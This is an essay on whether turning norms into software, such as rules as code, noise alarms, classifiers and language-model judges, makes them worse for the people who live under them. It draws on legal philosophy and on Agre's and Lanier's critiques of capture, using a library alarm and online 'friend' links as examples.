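# Do machine-executable norms become worse for the people who live under them?

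## What it takes to make a norm executable, and four ways it could do harm

A norm is machine-executable when a machine can apply it to a case without a person interpreting it first. Examples include a benefit formula that a welfare agency's computer runs on each claim, a filter that removes posts from a social network, and the camera system that checks balls and strikes in baseball. People used to make all of these decisions by judgment, and in many places they still do. Governments, online platforms and AI developers are moving such decisions into software because it is cheap and fast, and because it treats like cases alike. Critics argue that the software version is less nuanced than the norm it replaces, or that people change their behavior to suit it.

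### Norms, rules and standards

A norm is a shared standard of what people should or should not do, whether it comes from law, a house rule or custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts as norms both the ban on theft and the rules about how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Children learn much of this without being deliberately taught. Many norms are tacit, meaning people apply them reliably but cannot fully state them. For example, most adults know at once when a stranger is standing too close, but few could give the distance in centimeters or say how it changes in a crowded elevator.

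Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that few norms reduce to formal rule statements. They count even the numerical speed limit as a hard case, because someone judging a driver will ask whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. Those questions are part of the norm as people apply it, although strictly they bear on whether the driver deserves a ticket, not on whether the car exceeded the limit.

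Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes its test in advance (50 km/h), while a standard leaves the test to judgment in the case (drive with care). Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the difference is one of timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate matter. This distinction is relevant to computers because they can handle a thousand conditions as easily as one, provided somebody has supplied them beforehand.

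Even rules can be unclear in some cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bars vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a pair of roller skates may or may not be one. Guides to interpretation cannot remove the doubt, since they use general words too. Hart uses the term "open texture" for the way a general word has clear cases but leaves others unsettled. This happens partly because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and partly because their aims remain incomplete until those facts arise. Until a child turns up with an electric toy car, for example, nobody has decided how much of the park's peace to give up for the child's pleasure. If rule-makers fix the meaning of "vehicle" anyway, Hart writes, they settle such questions "in advance,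 but also in the dark".

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that even seemingly clear cases were clear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park ought to keep it out without asking what the rule was for.

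Discretion is the authority to decide a case by judgment when the rule does not settle it or fits it badly. A park keeper uses discretion when he lets the toy car in. So does a bus driver who lets a child with a lost ticket ride home, even though the rule about tickets is clear.

Hart still thought fixed rules suited some conduct well. A flat rule against killing works because so few circumstances change anyone's view of a killing, and those few, such as self-defense, are easy to describe. Careful driving depends more on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing barely delays a driver, but even a short delay matters if he is taking a man who is bleeding to death to the hospital. This suggests a rough prediction that software should do best where few surrounding facts could change the verdict.

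Turning a norm into software takes two steps: formalizing it, which means restating it with fixed categories, conditions and outcomes, and then encoding it, which means writing the formalized norm in a language a computer can run. Codification is the older practice of writing down custom or case law as an official text, which people continue to interpret.

### A library alarm

A hypothetical library has one rule, "be quiet", which a librarian enforces by walking over and talking to anyone who is noisy. The library then switches to microphones on the reading tables and an alarm that sounds at 50 decibels. That threshold is sensible, since a noise chart from the American Academy of Audiology (2023) lists a whisper at 30 decibels, a quiet library at 40 and normal conversation at 60. But whoever installs the alarm has to make four choices that the librarian never had to make in advance.

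A microphone measures sound pressure, so the library has to use that as a stand-in for quiet, though the two match only loosely. Flindell (2015), in *Human response to sound*, estimates that measured level explains about a third of the variation in how people respond to sound. Another third comes from the setting and from people's sensitivities and attitudes, and the rest is effectively random. Two people murmuring at 45 decibels would not set off the alarm, but a student memorizing a list next to them may be worse off than beside a humming fan. Ellermeier and Zimmer (2014), in *The psychoacoustics of the irrelevant sound effect*, review experiments in which people memorize sequences of digits or letters while ignoring background speech. Speech raises their errors by about half on average, while steady noise does no harm, and the playback level does not seem to matter. Ellermeier and Hellbrück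 (1998), in *Is level irrelevant in "Irrelevant speech"?*, found that speech impaired recall as much at 60 decibels as at 75.

Both of those levels would set off the alarm, so applying the result to a murmur at 45 is an extrapolation. The effect is also much weaker for understanding a text than for recalling items in order, and most people in a library are reading. Still, loudness is clearly not the only thing that disturbs them.

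Responding only to loudness can also be an advantage. Suppose two pairs of students are talking at 58 decibels, one pair in English and the other in a language the librarian does not know. She hushes only the second pair because the unfamiliar speech catches her ear. The alarm would sound for both, which is the better result according to the evidence Ellermeier and Zimmer review, because speech in an unknown language disrupts memory as much as speech in one's own. People's hunches about noise are unreliable in general. *Evidence of a metacognitive illusion in stimulus-specific prospective judgments of distraction* found that listeners misjudged beforehand how much particular speech would distract them. In the test itself, speech played forwards and speech played backwards each reduced recall by about 0.7 of a digit in lists of eight.

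The alarm also imposes a sharp boundary on quiet, which is a matter of degree. A conversation at 49.8 decibels may run all afternoon while one at 50.2 sets off the siren, though hardly anyone could hear the difference. In return, the library gets a limit that is the same at five in the afternoon as at nine in the morning. The librarian is strict at nine, but by five she is tired and lets a conversation at 60 decibels go on, so people who can only come after work get a noisier room.

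The library also has to write down its exceptions. It lists the fire drill, the closing announcement and the children's story hour, but the siren still goes off when a man collapses between the shelves and a reader shouts for help. Rain could set it off too. The audiology chart puts moderate rainfall at 50 decibels, so a wet afternoon under a glass roof could keep the alarm going even if nobody speaks. The staff can add both cases to the list the next morning, until something else happens that they didn't foresee. A librarian can handle the shout and the rain without a list. However, the freedom that lets her excuse a shout for help also lets her excuse a friend who takes phone calls by the window, which the alarm would not do.

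Finally, somebody has to settle disputes. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, retells the park story from a scooter rider's point of view. The rider stops at the sign, decides that it applies only to cars and motorcycles, and goes in. A police officer reads the sign differently and issues a fine. The rider can at least argue with the officer. Now suppose that in the library, three alarms in a week automatically suspend a reader's card. A woman loses hers because the microphone on her table picked up laughter from the next table, and the staff at the desk have no way to undo the suspension. The library could give them one, but that would also let the librarian make exceptions for favorites again.

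The machine may provide better evidence than the librarian, though. When she accuses a man of talking and he denies it, it is her word against his, and she is also the judge. A logged reading of 41 decibels at his table at ten past three would clear him.

### Four technical forms

The alarm is only one way to build such a system, and other designs put the same four choices in other places.

The simplest form of executable norm is a fixed data field. The library's booking page requires each reader to choose "silent study" or "group work" before booking a seat. Nothing on the page looks like a norm, but a reader who plans to work silently and take one urgent call at noon can't enter that, so the library's records will never show that anyone wanted to do this.

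The alarm runs on an executable rule: if the level passes 50 decibels and no listed exception applies, sound the siren. Anyone who can read the code can see the stand-in, the boundary and the exceptions. That visibility is much of the appeal of rules as code, the government projects that publish or draft law as executable code alongside the legal text. Open texture limits how much of the law can be handled this way. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes training legal AI on formally verified law, accepts that weighing one legal principle against another requires judgments that do not follow deductively from any premises.

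To build a trained classifier, librarians would listen to thousands of recordings and mark each one as acceptable or disturbing, instead of writing conditions. A learning program would then fit a statistical boundary to their answers. The classifier might well distinguish a murmur from a fan, which the alarm cannot do. But if the librarians tended to mark foreign speech as disturbing, the classifier would reproduce that bias, and nobody could discover it by reading the code.

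The last form leaves the norm in prose. A language model is given the instruction "be quiet, out of consideration for other readers" and a description of the scene, and returns a verdict. Nobody has to pick a number of decibels or think of medical emergencies beforehand. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that such verdicts follow both the text and the purpose of a rule, much as people's do. But *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that verdicts shifted on 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the model, when the model was given the whole ruleset instead of the one rule. Some American judges already consult chatbots about contested words such as "landscaping", according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026).

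### What would count as worse

The fair comparison for the alarm is with norms as people really apply them, bias and inconsistency included, rather than with an ideal librarian, who would hear everything, favor no one and outperform the alarm. A community's norms can be more or less fair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that what counts as a rule in practice can easily differ from the rule that people announce.

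People apply even Hart's park rule inconsistently. David Turner built an online game that asks players which of a series of cases break a "no vehicles in the park" rule. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu analyzed the answers of 36,902 players and found 9,432 different complete sets of answers. Only 11.7% of players gave the most popular set. The second and third most popular sets differed only on a broken wartime tank in a memorial, a case much like Fuller's truck. Most of the players came from Hacker News, a technology forum, and Luu expects the general public to agree even less.

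The 11.7% may overstate how much people disagree about any one case. If nine people in ten gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, and each answer was independent of the others, only about 12% would give the majority answer to all twenty. So people can agree fairly well about each case and still be hard to predict over a long run of cases, which anyone who lives under a norm for years will face.

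Measured against that baseline, the charge that executable norms degrade the originals breaks up into four questions that evidence can answer.

1. Does the executable version match the norm? Researchers can put the same cases to people and to the program and compare the verdicts, or ask several people to encode the same text and see whether their programs agree. The murmur at 45 decibels is a mismatch.

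2. Do people reshape their conduct to fit it? Readers might learn to murmur at 48 decibels all day, or give up laughing altogether. Comparing verdicts will not reveal this, because even an alarm that matched the librarian on every case could have such effects. Someone has to observe what people did before the change and what they did after it.

3. Can the norm still change? Suppose that students start coming to the library mainly to work together. A librarian's tolerance for talk would creep upward without anybody deciding that it should. The alarm stays at 50 until a person with the password changes it, and that person could also change it in every branch overnight. Software may therefore speed up deliberate change while it stops the gradual kind.

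4. Who gains and who loses, compared with human judgment, and can they contest the result? The students whom the librarian used to single out are better off with the alarm. A man with poor hearing, who talks loudly without knowing it and whom she would have left alone, is worse off. An error rate for the whole room would hide both of them, and an alarm that makes fewer mistakes than the librarian could still pile its mistakes onto a handful of people. For them a great deal hangs on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge how someone, or some machine, read or applied a norm. The woman with the suspended card has to find out which alarms counted against her and reach somebody with the power to cancel them, and she has to manage it before her exams.

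## The case that norms need interpretation, and that code removes it

Each time the librarian got up from her desk, she had to decide what "be quiet" meant for the people in front of her. One tradition in legal and political thought treats that decision as part of the norm. On this view, a version that needs no decision is a different norm, and probably a worse one. The tradition is much older than computers, and one of its founding disputes was whether Germany should put its law into a single book.

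### The German dispute of 1814

In June 1814, less than three months after the allies against Napoleon entered Paris, the Heidelberg law professor Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut finished a pamphlet calling for one civil code for all the German states. He wrote it in two weeks at most, according to *Thibaut und Savigny* (Stern, 1914), an edition of writings from both sides of the debate.

Thibaut's complaints were practical. Germany's native laws were a heap of contradictory local provisions that not even judges and lawyers could learn properly. They also had so many gaps that courts kept falling back on Roman law, whose authentic text nobody had and whose surviving copies disagreed. Anyone who did business across the border of a small state ran into different rules. Thibaut wanted the country's best jurists to write clear and complete provisions for everyone, with exceptions only where local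 conditions demanded them. He expected this to take two to four years.

Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a law professor in Berlin, replied the same year with *On the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence*. He compared law to language. People develop a language's grammar by speaking, without designing it, and grammarians describe it later. He argued that law too starts in custom and shared belief, and that jurists refine it as life grows more complicated. The HET Website's *Friedrich Carl von Savigny, 1779-1861* describes this as an "organic" theory, in which law and society develop together.

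A legal code can only record what its drafters understand of legal practice at the time. If they have misunderstood it, their misunderstanding becomes binding. Savigny thought the jurists of 1814 had not yet mastered their Roman and German sources. He thought a code would preserve their errors, and that later lawyers would study the code instead of the sources that could have corrected it.

Savigny also denied that a code could cover every case, because new cases keep arising. He thought a different kind of completeness was possible. Just as anyone who knows two sides of a triangle and the angle between them can work out the rest, jurists who have grasped the leading principles of the law can work out how to decide a case that nobody foresaw. But he thought few ages have jurists that good, and that when such jurists exist, the only reason for them to write a code would be to provide for a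 worse age to come.

Stern argues, against the prevailing opinion, that Savigny opposed codification in general, not only in his own time. Germany's civil code took effect in 1900, after more than twenty years of drafting, and jurists trained in Savigny's school had done much of the groundwork. That history fits a warning against codifying too early better than a warning against codifying at all.

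### Knowledge that the rules leave out

Savigny tied his argument to the spirit of a people, which is hard to identify or test. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott made a related argument without relying on it. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can put into rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. People pick up practical knowledge by working alongside someone who has it. A beginner can follow a recipe's instruction to simmer a sauce until it thickens and still ruin the sauce. Oakeshott held that every activity, from cooking to governing, needs both kinds of knowledge. He criticized people who treat technical knowledge as the whole because it is the only part they can write down.

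This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to encode a tacit norm. A programmer who asks the librarian for her rules will get only the part of her knowledge that she can state. The program will run without the rest, and nothing in it will show that anything is missing. But Oakeshott was writing about rules. A classifier trained on thousands of the librarian's decisions doesn't depend on what she can state, and his argument does not settle how much of her practical knowledge it could learn.

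The American political scientist James C. Scott described what can happen when officials act on the written part alone. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with foresters in Prussia and Saxony, who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species so that they could count the timber and predict the yield. The first crop did very well, and because trees grow slowly, the scheme looked like a success for decades. Later plantings did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

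Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the local know-how that such schemes destroy. In one of his examples, Paris taxi drivers protested against the authorities by obeying the traffic code to the letter, and traffic jammed. The written rules had worked only because drivers used judgment about when to ignore them. The protest was close to an experiment on norms, because it removed the drivers' discretion and left the text unchanged. A programmer who encodes the text faithfully does roughly the same thing.

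Scott chose disasters as his cases, though, and he said that the worst of them needed an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist it. He also acknowledged that standardized records can reveal things that local knowledge misses. The American disease-control agency first recognized Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through uniform reports from many hospitals, when no single doctor had seen enough cases to notice a pattern. His book therefore suggests that simplifying a practice is most dangerous where people with local knowledge cannot push back, not that it always ruins the practice.

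### Why written law stays open

Savigny distrusted written codes because they would fix the law, while modern critics of executable law defend written law because it leaves so much open to interpretation. They can both be right, since judges went on interpreting the German civil code after it took effect in 1900. In November 1923, Germany's highest civil court heard the case of a borrower who wanted to pay off a pre-war mortgage in marks that inflation had made nearly worthless. Currency law treated all marks as equal, but the court relied on the civil code's requirement of good faith and held that the lender could demand more. A program that subtracted payments from the balance would have released the mortgage. However, the court was slow, and by the time it ruled, many other borrowers had already paid off their debts in nearly worthless marks.

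In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt explains that the words of a law have no effect on a case until somebody decides what they mean there. Several readings are usually possible, especially with terms such as "reasonable" or "good faith", so whoever picks one owes the other side reasons, and the other side can argue for a different one. If they can't agree, an independent court decides what the rule means, rather than the government that wrote it. Hildebrandt considers this the core of the rule of law.

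Suppose a government writes the rule as a program. Its programmers have to settle the exact scope of every term, and Hildebrandt points out that this is itself an act of interpretation. They do it once, in advance, for every future case. If the program then applies itself, the government can "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". The affected person has no chance to offer another reading before the program applies the rule.

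This is what Hildebrandt means by saying that code-driven law "freezes the future". Programmers can keep adding exceptions, as the library's staff could, but she expects them always to lag behind, because the future is open as well as unknown. People act on their expectations of what others will do, including how others will respond to the rules, and this creates situations that nobody could have foreseen. A system that learns from new data has the same problem. If it estimates the probability that a claimant is committing fraud, somebody still has to set in advance the probability at which payments stop.

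A defender of executable rules could answer that people want to know where they stand, and that under a frozen rule they at least do. Hildebrandt has two responses. The first draws on the German jurist Gustav Radbruch, who held that law serves certainty, justice and public policy, and that these aims often conflict. A system that always puts certainty first gives up on the other two. That seems right, though incomplete. Her second response is that legal certainty itself depends on people being able to contest the rules, because a norm that has survived challenge has a stronger claim on them than one that officials merely enforce. This may be true of a legal system over many years, but it is less convincing for a single mother who wants to know tonight whether her rent money will arrive, and who might well prefer a rigid answer now to a better-reasoned one months later.

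### Legality and legalism

In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver contrasts two attitudes to law. Legalism treats rules as commands from above that people simply have to follow. Legality treats law as a relationship in which citizens have some part, however distant, in making the rules and deciding what they require in a particular case. Diver accepts that no legal system fully achieves legality, but he worries that software built to enforce rules pushes a system toward legalism, whatever its builders intend.

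Part of the reason is speed. A written rule has no effect until somebody reads it and acts, and in between they may notice that it makes no sense in the case at hand, or decide to challenge it. Diver counts this inertness as one of text's virtues. The execution of code, by contrast, is "effectively immediate, and clear-edged", and if two coded rules fit together badly, the program may go wrong without anyone noticing.

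Code also limits the vocabulary of law. Diver argues that once programmers build legal concepts into a system, a right turns into a permission attached to a user account, and a duty turns into a fixed path through a series of screens. The formal languages that governments use also restrict what a rule can express, so a lawmaker who knows that a policy has to be written in one may drop the parts that don't fit. The New Zealand government's Better Rules project reported that it is difficult to produce rules for machines when the policy wasn't developed with that in mind. Diver reads this as a hint that policymakers will start to shape policy to suit the software. People who complain face the same limit, because they have to describe their situation in the system's categories.

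Coded rules also go out of date. Lawyers in Britain and elsewhere say that a statute is "always speaking", meaning that courts read its old words in light of new circumstances. Diver writes that a coded version risks being "never listening". If a legislature amends the statute or a court reinterprets it, the code stays the same until somebody updates it.

### From marked-up text to self-enforcing law

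Diver arranges rules-as-code projects along a spectrum by how much of the work of law the software takes over. He judges several of them favorably and does not conclude that governments should keep computers away from law.

At the mild end, drafters tag the parts of a statute so that a computer can tell a section heading from a subsection. The British government's public database of legislation works this way, and lets people search for a particular provision or see which provisions were in force on a given date. The tags describe the document's structure, not its meaning, and people rarely dispute structure. Diver searched a database of case law for disputes about whether a piece of text counted as a "section" or an "article" and found none. He thinks these tools strengthen legal protection, because people who can find the relevant law can build better arguments.

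Further along, drafters use software to check a bill's logic before it becomes law. The software may catch a reference to a provision that doesn't exist, or a combination of conditions that nobody could satisfy. The legislature still passes ordinary text, open to the usual arguments about what it means. Diver approves of this too, because it spares people from going to court over drafting mistakes and leaves the courts more time for disputes that matter. But he warns that the logical model used for these checks becomes riskier if an agency later uses it to tell citizens what their rights are, because a statute's meaning also depends on case law and constitutional principles that the model leaves out.

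Some programming languages are designed specifically for law. The Dutch tax authority writes rules in RegelSpraak, which resembles ordinary Dutch but requires every rule to be written as a result followed by its conditions. Catala, first designed for French tax law, places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, and a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. This readability lets lawyers check the program, but Diver also sees a risk in it. Readers may mistake code that looks like law for the law itself, and forget that it is one interpretation that a machine will apply automatically. He suggests that coded rules aimed at citizens should perhaps look more technical to prevent this mistake.

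The most extreme case is law that a legislature enacts directly as code, with a readable version generated from it afterwards. Diver rejects this outright. His best argument is that when a judge finds a gap in such a law and writes a ruling in words, somebody has to turn the ruling into code, and that person probably works for the executive branch. The executive would then be interpreting the judgment that was supposed to restrain it. Diver concludes from this that coded rules should never have legal effect of their own.

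A person who reads on a government website's benefits calculator that she is ineligible may never apply, even if the calculator has no legal force. Diver recognizes this, and says a great deal depends on whether the designers make it clear that the output is only an interpretation. He gives no evidence on how well such warnings work, and says several of his questions need empirical research.

### Law was already rigid in places

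Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, offer a sympathetic critique of this line of thought, which they call the "legal theory of code" and associate with Hildebrandt and two other legal scholars, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy. They deal only with technology that makes breaking a rule impossible or extremely difficult. That includes the booking page that offers only "silent study" or "group work", but not the library's alarm, because a reader can still talk and put up with the siren.

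Their main objection is that the theory compares code with an unrepresentative part of law. The comparison is with crime, contract and injury cases, in which people decide for themselves how to comply and courts work out the details afterwards. Modern states also issue technical regulations that leave much less to argue about. For example, a building owner has a general duty not to injure people through carelessness, and can meet it in many ways, but may also have to install a fire alarm of a certain specification. Governments have issued vast numbers of these technical rules since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly without software. If leaving little room for interpretation is a defect, much ordinary law already has it.

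This is a good point against anyone who thinks that rigid rules arrived with computers, but it is less damaging to Hildebrandt and Diver than it first appears. A building inspector who finds an odd but safe installation can consider letting it pass, and the owner can argue with her before anything happens. A system that automatically withholds the building permit allows neither, even if the text of the rule is the same.

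Ződi and Bódig also argue that norms still guide people when they are built into code, but they guide different people. They use Brownsword's example of a golf club that used to penalize players for driving carts off the path, then bought carts that use satellite positioning to stay on it. The old rule guided the players, who now have nothing to decide. The people who program the carts and choose the permitted route do have decisions to make, and the law can regulate them. Brownsword had concluded that such technology is no longer normative at all, but Ződi and Bódig think this overlooks these people.

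Suppose a player has a heart attack on the far side of the course and the cart will not leave the path to reach him. Somebody chose the route and may be liable for it, which is useful to his family's lawyer but doesn't help the friend at the wheel get to him. Moving responsibility to the designers protects people only if those people can reach the designers, preferably before something goes wrong. Ződi and Bódig are not confident about this either. They describe how the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, but lets the platforms determine, for example, how far free expression extends under their rules. Courts and regulators step in only occasionally. So the critics of the theory share much of its concern about power, even though they reject its claim that something conceptually new has happened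 to law.

### Programs need interpreting too

The American law professor James Grimmelmann (2023), in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, challenges a different assumption, that a program means whatever it does. He imagines a cash machine with a bug that makes it pay $1,000 to anyone who holds down six particular buttons at once. If the program's behavior settled its meaning, people could empty the machines this way and keep the money. Almost nobody accepts that, so people must already distinguish what a program did from what it was supposed to do.

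Grimmelmann distinguishes three meanings of a program. The naive functional meaning is what the program does on a particular computer on a particular occasion. The literal functional meaning is what it would do on a computer that worked correctly. The ordinary functional meaning is what it would do on such a computer if the program also had no bugs. A power surge can make the naive meaning differ from the literal one, and a programmer's mistake can make the literal meaning differ from the ordinary one. No computer can determine by itself what counts as working correctly or as a bug. That depends on the conventions of a technical community, which is why Grimmelmann calls the literal and ordinary meanings "inescapably social".

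He refers to a real case with similar facts, *Kennison v Daire* (1986), in which a man in Adelaide had closed his bank account but kept the card. The bank had programmed its machine to pay out, when it was offline, to anyone with a card and the matching number, and it gave him $200. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny. The program had worked as the bank designed it, but the judges still asked what the bank had consented to, and they did not think the machine's behavior settled that question.

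Diver's description of code therefore needs qualifying, because execution can be immediate without being final. People can still interpret the norm, but they now do so after the code has taken effect. That order suited the bank, which had lawyers and could wait for its $200. It suits people much less when the system has taken something from them, as with the reader whose library card it suspended just before her exams.

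The conventions that Grimmelmann describes also belong to programmers rather than to the people who live under the norm. When a reader shouts for help and sets off the library's alarm, an engineer who tests it against its specification will find that it works. The fault lies in the specification's interpretation of "be quiet", which the engineer may have no reason to call a bug. Readers would need some way to object that the norm is wrong even though the program meets its specification.

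### What an override can repair

Hildebrandt accepts that the output of an automated system remains contestable as long as a court can review it. At a minimum, she wants people to have an effective right of appeal, an explanation of how the system works and a legal justification for the decision. She insists that the justification is separate from the explanation. A claimant can know which line of code led to her rejection without knowing why the law permits it.

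Hildebrandt objects to stopping there because she predicts that coded rules will misjudge many unusual cases, so appeals will surge and the savings that attracted the government will disappear. She expects that legislators will then be tempted to restrict appeals. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence that it has happened, and a government could also respond by fixing the program.

A delay and a human with the power to intervene would address most of the complaint that code acts before anyone can object. The library could hold each suspension for a week and let the staff at the desk cancel it. But the staff would need to see more than the system records. If the screen shows three alarms and has no field for "the noise came from the next table", the woman has to persuade them of something the database cannot record. Diver adds that when staff regularly work around a system to reach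 sensible results, their discretion may become harder for outsiders to see than it was before.

The loss from closing the gap between rule and effect is also easy to exaggerate. Neither Hildebrandt nor Diver measures how often people use that gap. Diver concedes that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to consult, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may get little from the possibility of another reading. Officials can use the same gap to turn away people they dislike, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought judges used it to make law after the fact.

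An override also changes only one result. After the library's staff cancel a suspension, the alarm stays set at 50 decibels and will catch another reader tomorrow. Somebody has to collect the cancellations, notice that they have a common cause, and change the program. A court's ruling that a scooter is not a vehicle, by contrast, applies to the next rider too, and over the years such rulings shift the meaning of the rule.

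## The case that people reshape themselves to fit the categories: online "friends"

The critics so far have mostly objected to how programmers translate a norm into code. Other critics would worry about the library's alarm even if, on its first day, it had gone off for exactly the noises the librarian would have objected to. After a few years of talking at 48 decibels, readers may come to believe that consideration for others means staying under 50. A researcher who then compared the alarm with readers' judgments would find a close match, but only because those judgments had changed to fit the alarm.

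### Capture in five stages

In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), the American computer scientist Philip Agre contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one, in which Big Brother watches what people do, comes from experience with secret police. The other, which Agre called capture, comes from ordinary business computing. An organization rearranges an activity so that a computer can track it, and people then have to act in units the computer can record. Agre compared these units to the parts of a language.

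Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides capture into five stages, with a library's lending system as one example. In the first stage, analysis, a systems analyst studies what people already do and reduces it to basic elements. In the library, these might be patrons, books and a few actions, such as checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing.

In the second stage, articulation, the analyst works out a formal grammar that can generate every sequence of actions the library permits. For example, patrons can return a book only after somebody has checked it out. The grammar may draw on rules that people follow but have never stated.

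The library then enforces the grammar, a stage called imposition. It might introduce step-by-step procedures, or install a theft detector and post a guard at the door to stop people from taking books they haven't checked out. Instrumentation may happen at the same time or much later. The library puts bar codes on the books and scans them at each transaction, so that the computer can track what people do. In the last stage, elaboration, the library finds other uses for the accumulated records. Agre's examples of what these could be include giving advice, marketing, surveillance and evaluating people's performance.

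The analyst's list of actions started as a description of what people did, and imposition turns it into a norm. A woman who used to pass a book to a friend at the next table for the weekend now has to return it first so that he can check it out, or break a rule that didn't exist before.

Agre doesn't claim that capture always changes an activity deeply. People may resist the extra work, be slowed down by it, or use the system "in a superficial way", entering whatever the system accepts and carrying on as before. He also describes a trade-off for designers, since a system that imposes more structure can do more with its records but takes more effort to use.

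People may adapt to a machine even when it only observes them and doesn't ask them to do anything. Agre discusses a public display that used a camera to detect when passers-by glanced at it, and took a glance as a sign of interest in the current topic. Its designers had not intended glances as commands, but once people realized that the display was responding to their heads, they wanted cues to show them how to control it. This was only the designers' informal impression, but it suggests that a trained classifier would not end the problem. People who know that a machine is classifying their behavior have a reason to make that behavior easier or harder to classify, as when users of social platforms misspell words to get past a filter.

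### Lock-in and value capture

In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier uses MIDI, a standard that lets electronic instruments communicate, to explain why poor categories survive. MIDI represents music as separate notes that start and stop, which fits a keyboard much better than a singer sliding between two pitches. So many instruments and programs came to depend on it that replacing it became impractical, which Lanier calls lock-in. A review of the book at Fourmilab explains the parallel with social networks, which represent people as database entries with fields "chosen from a limited menu of choices". The reviewer adds that the choices resemble the demographic groups marketers use to target customers, and that this is no coincidence.

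In the Georgia Straight's *Q & A*, Lanier describes how such a menu might affect someone. A Facebook user picks a romantic status from a list, then deals with everybody she knows and makes plans through that status until it becomes, in his words, "real for you", even if she would otherwise have thought about her situation a little differently. Lanier believes that those little differences hold most of the meaning. The novelist Zadie Smith, quoted in The Next Web (2010), similarly asked whether Facebook's users were reducing the needs they felt in order to convince themselves that the software wasn't limited.

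Lanier concedes in the interview that Facebook is unlikely to change an adult who already has a job or a family and a settled personality. He is worried about 16-year-olds, who have to tend their public image constantly and can't move to a new town and start again as someone else. His evidence is what he has noticed in conversations with younger people, and he says it is up to them to judge themselves.

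Lanier's book, in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Friendship*, also compares Facebook's effect on friendship with the effect of computerized test-score analysis on education. Education has supplied better evidence on this question than friendship has, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen relies on it. His *Value Capture* (2024) describes people whose values are rich or still forming, and whose surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number. Value capture happens when the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. A relative of Nguyen's went on vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits, and the friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps.

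Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, according to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, applicants read about schools, visited them and asked themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby. Once the rankings began, most schools dropped their distinctive missions to protect their positions. Nguyen points out that incentives alone could explain this, since a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants whatever its staff believed. The applicants worry him more. Espeland and Sauder read their online discussions and concluded that most applicants cared about the ranking itself, not only about how employers would see it.

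Applicants who discuss rankings online may care about them more than other applicants do, so "most" could be an overstatement. In another of Nguyen's examples, incentives seem to matter less. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long warning that it was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and competed for higher rankings, although no reward depended on them.

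Nguyen thinks people can use a measure without being captured by it. A man who wants to feel less stiff can aim at a daily step count, ask himself after a few months whether it has helped, and drop it if it hasn't. Nguyen doesn't think capture is always wrong, since people often choose it and benefit from the motivation, but they stop adjusting their aims in response to how their lives are going. In a less obvious form, called application capture, an academic may still sincerely say she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by its citations.

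This means the friendship critics need to show that people use their Facebook list to decide who their friends are, or the total to decide whether they have enough of them. A man with 600 Facebook friends who does neither, and who would telephone four of them in a crisis, has not had his idea of friendship captured.

### How "friend" became a yes-or-no question

Two people can be friends for years without either declaring it. One can think the friendship is closer than the other does, and neither has to find out. Friendships also fade without anybody ending them.

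Friendster launched in 2002 to help people find dates and new friends through the friends they already had. To do this, it recorded each friendship as a link between two users. A link either existed or didn't, so a best friend and a colleague were recorded the same way. Both people had to agree to a link, and anyone looking at a user's profile could see it.

Agre's stages fit Friendster closely. The site reduced friendship to people and links, and allowed a short list of actions, such as sending a request and accepting one. On a website, the button that performs an action also records it, so Friendster didn't need bar codes to track what people did. Elaboration followed quickly. Users could view only the profiles of people within four links of their own, so a "friend" link also gave them access to more profiles, and they added acquaintances and interesting strangers to get that access.

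The American ethnographer danah boyd studied Friendster and then its successor MySpace by interviewing users and spending long periods on the sites. Her paper *Friends, Friendsters, and Top 8* (2006) lists thirteen reasons people gave for accepting someone as a friend. The first is that the two really are friends. Others are that a long list makes a person look popular, that MySpace lets only friends see a private profile, that refusing someone you know would be rude, and that saying yes is easier than saying no.

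The last two reasons point to a duty that the software created. A woman may be happy to leave it vague whether a colleague is a friend, but when he sends a request, she has to accept it or not. He will notice if she doesn't, and he may take being ignored as an answer.

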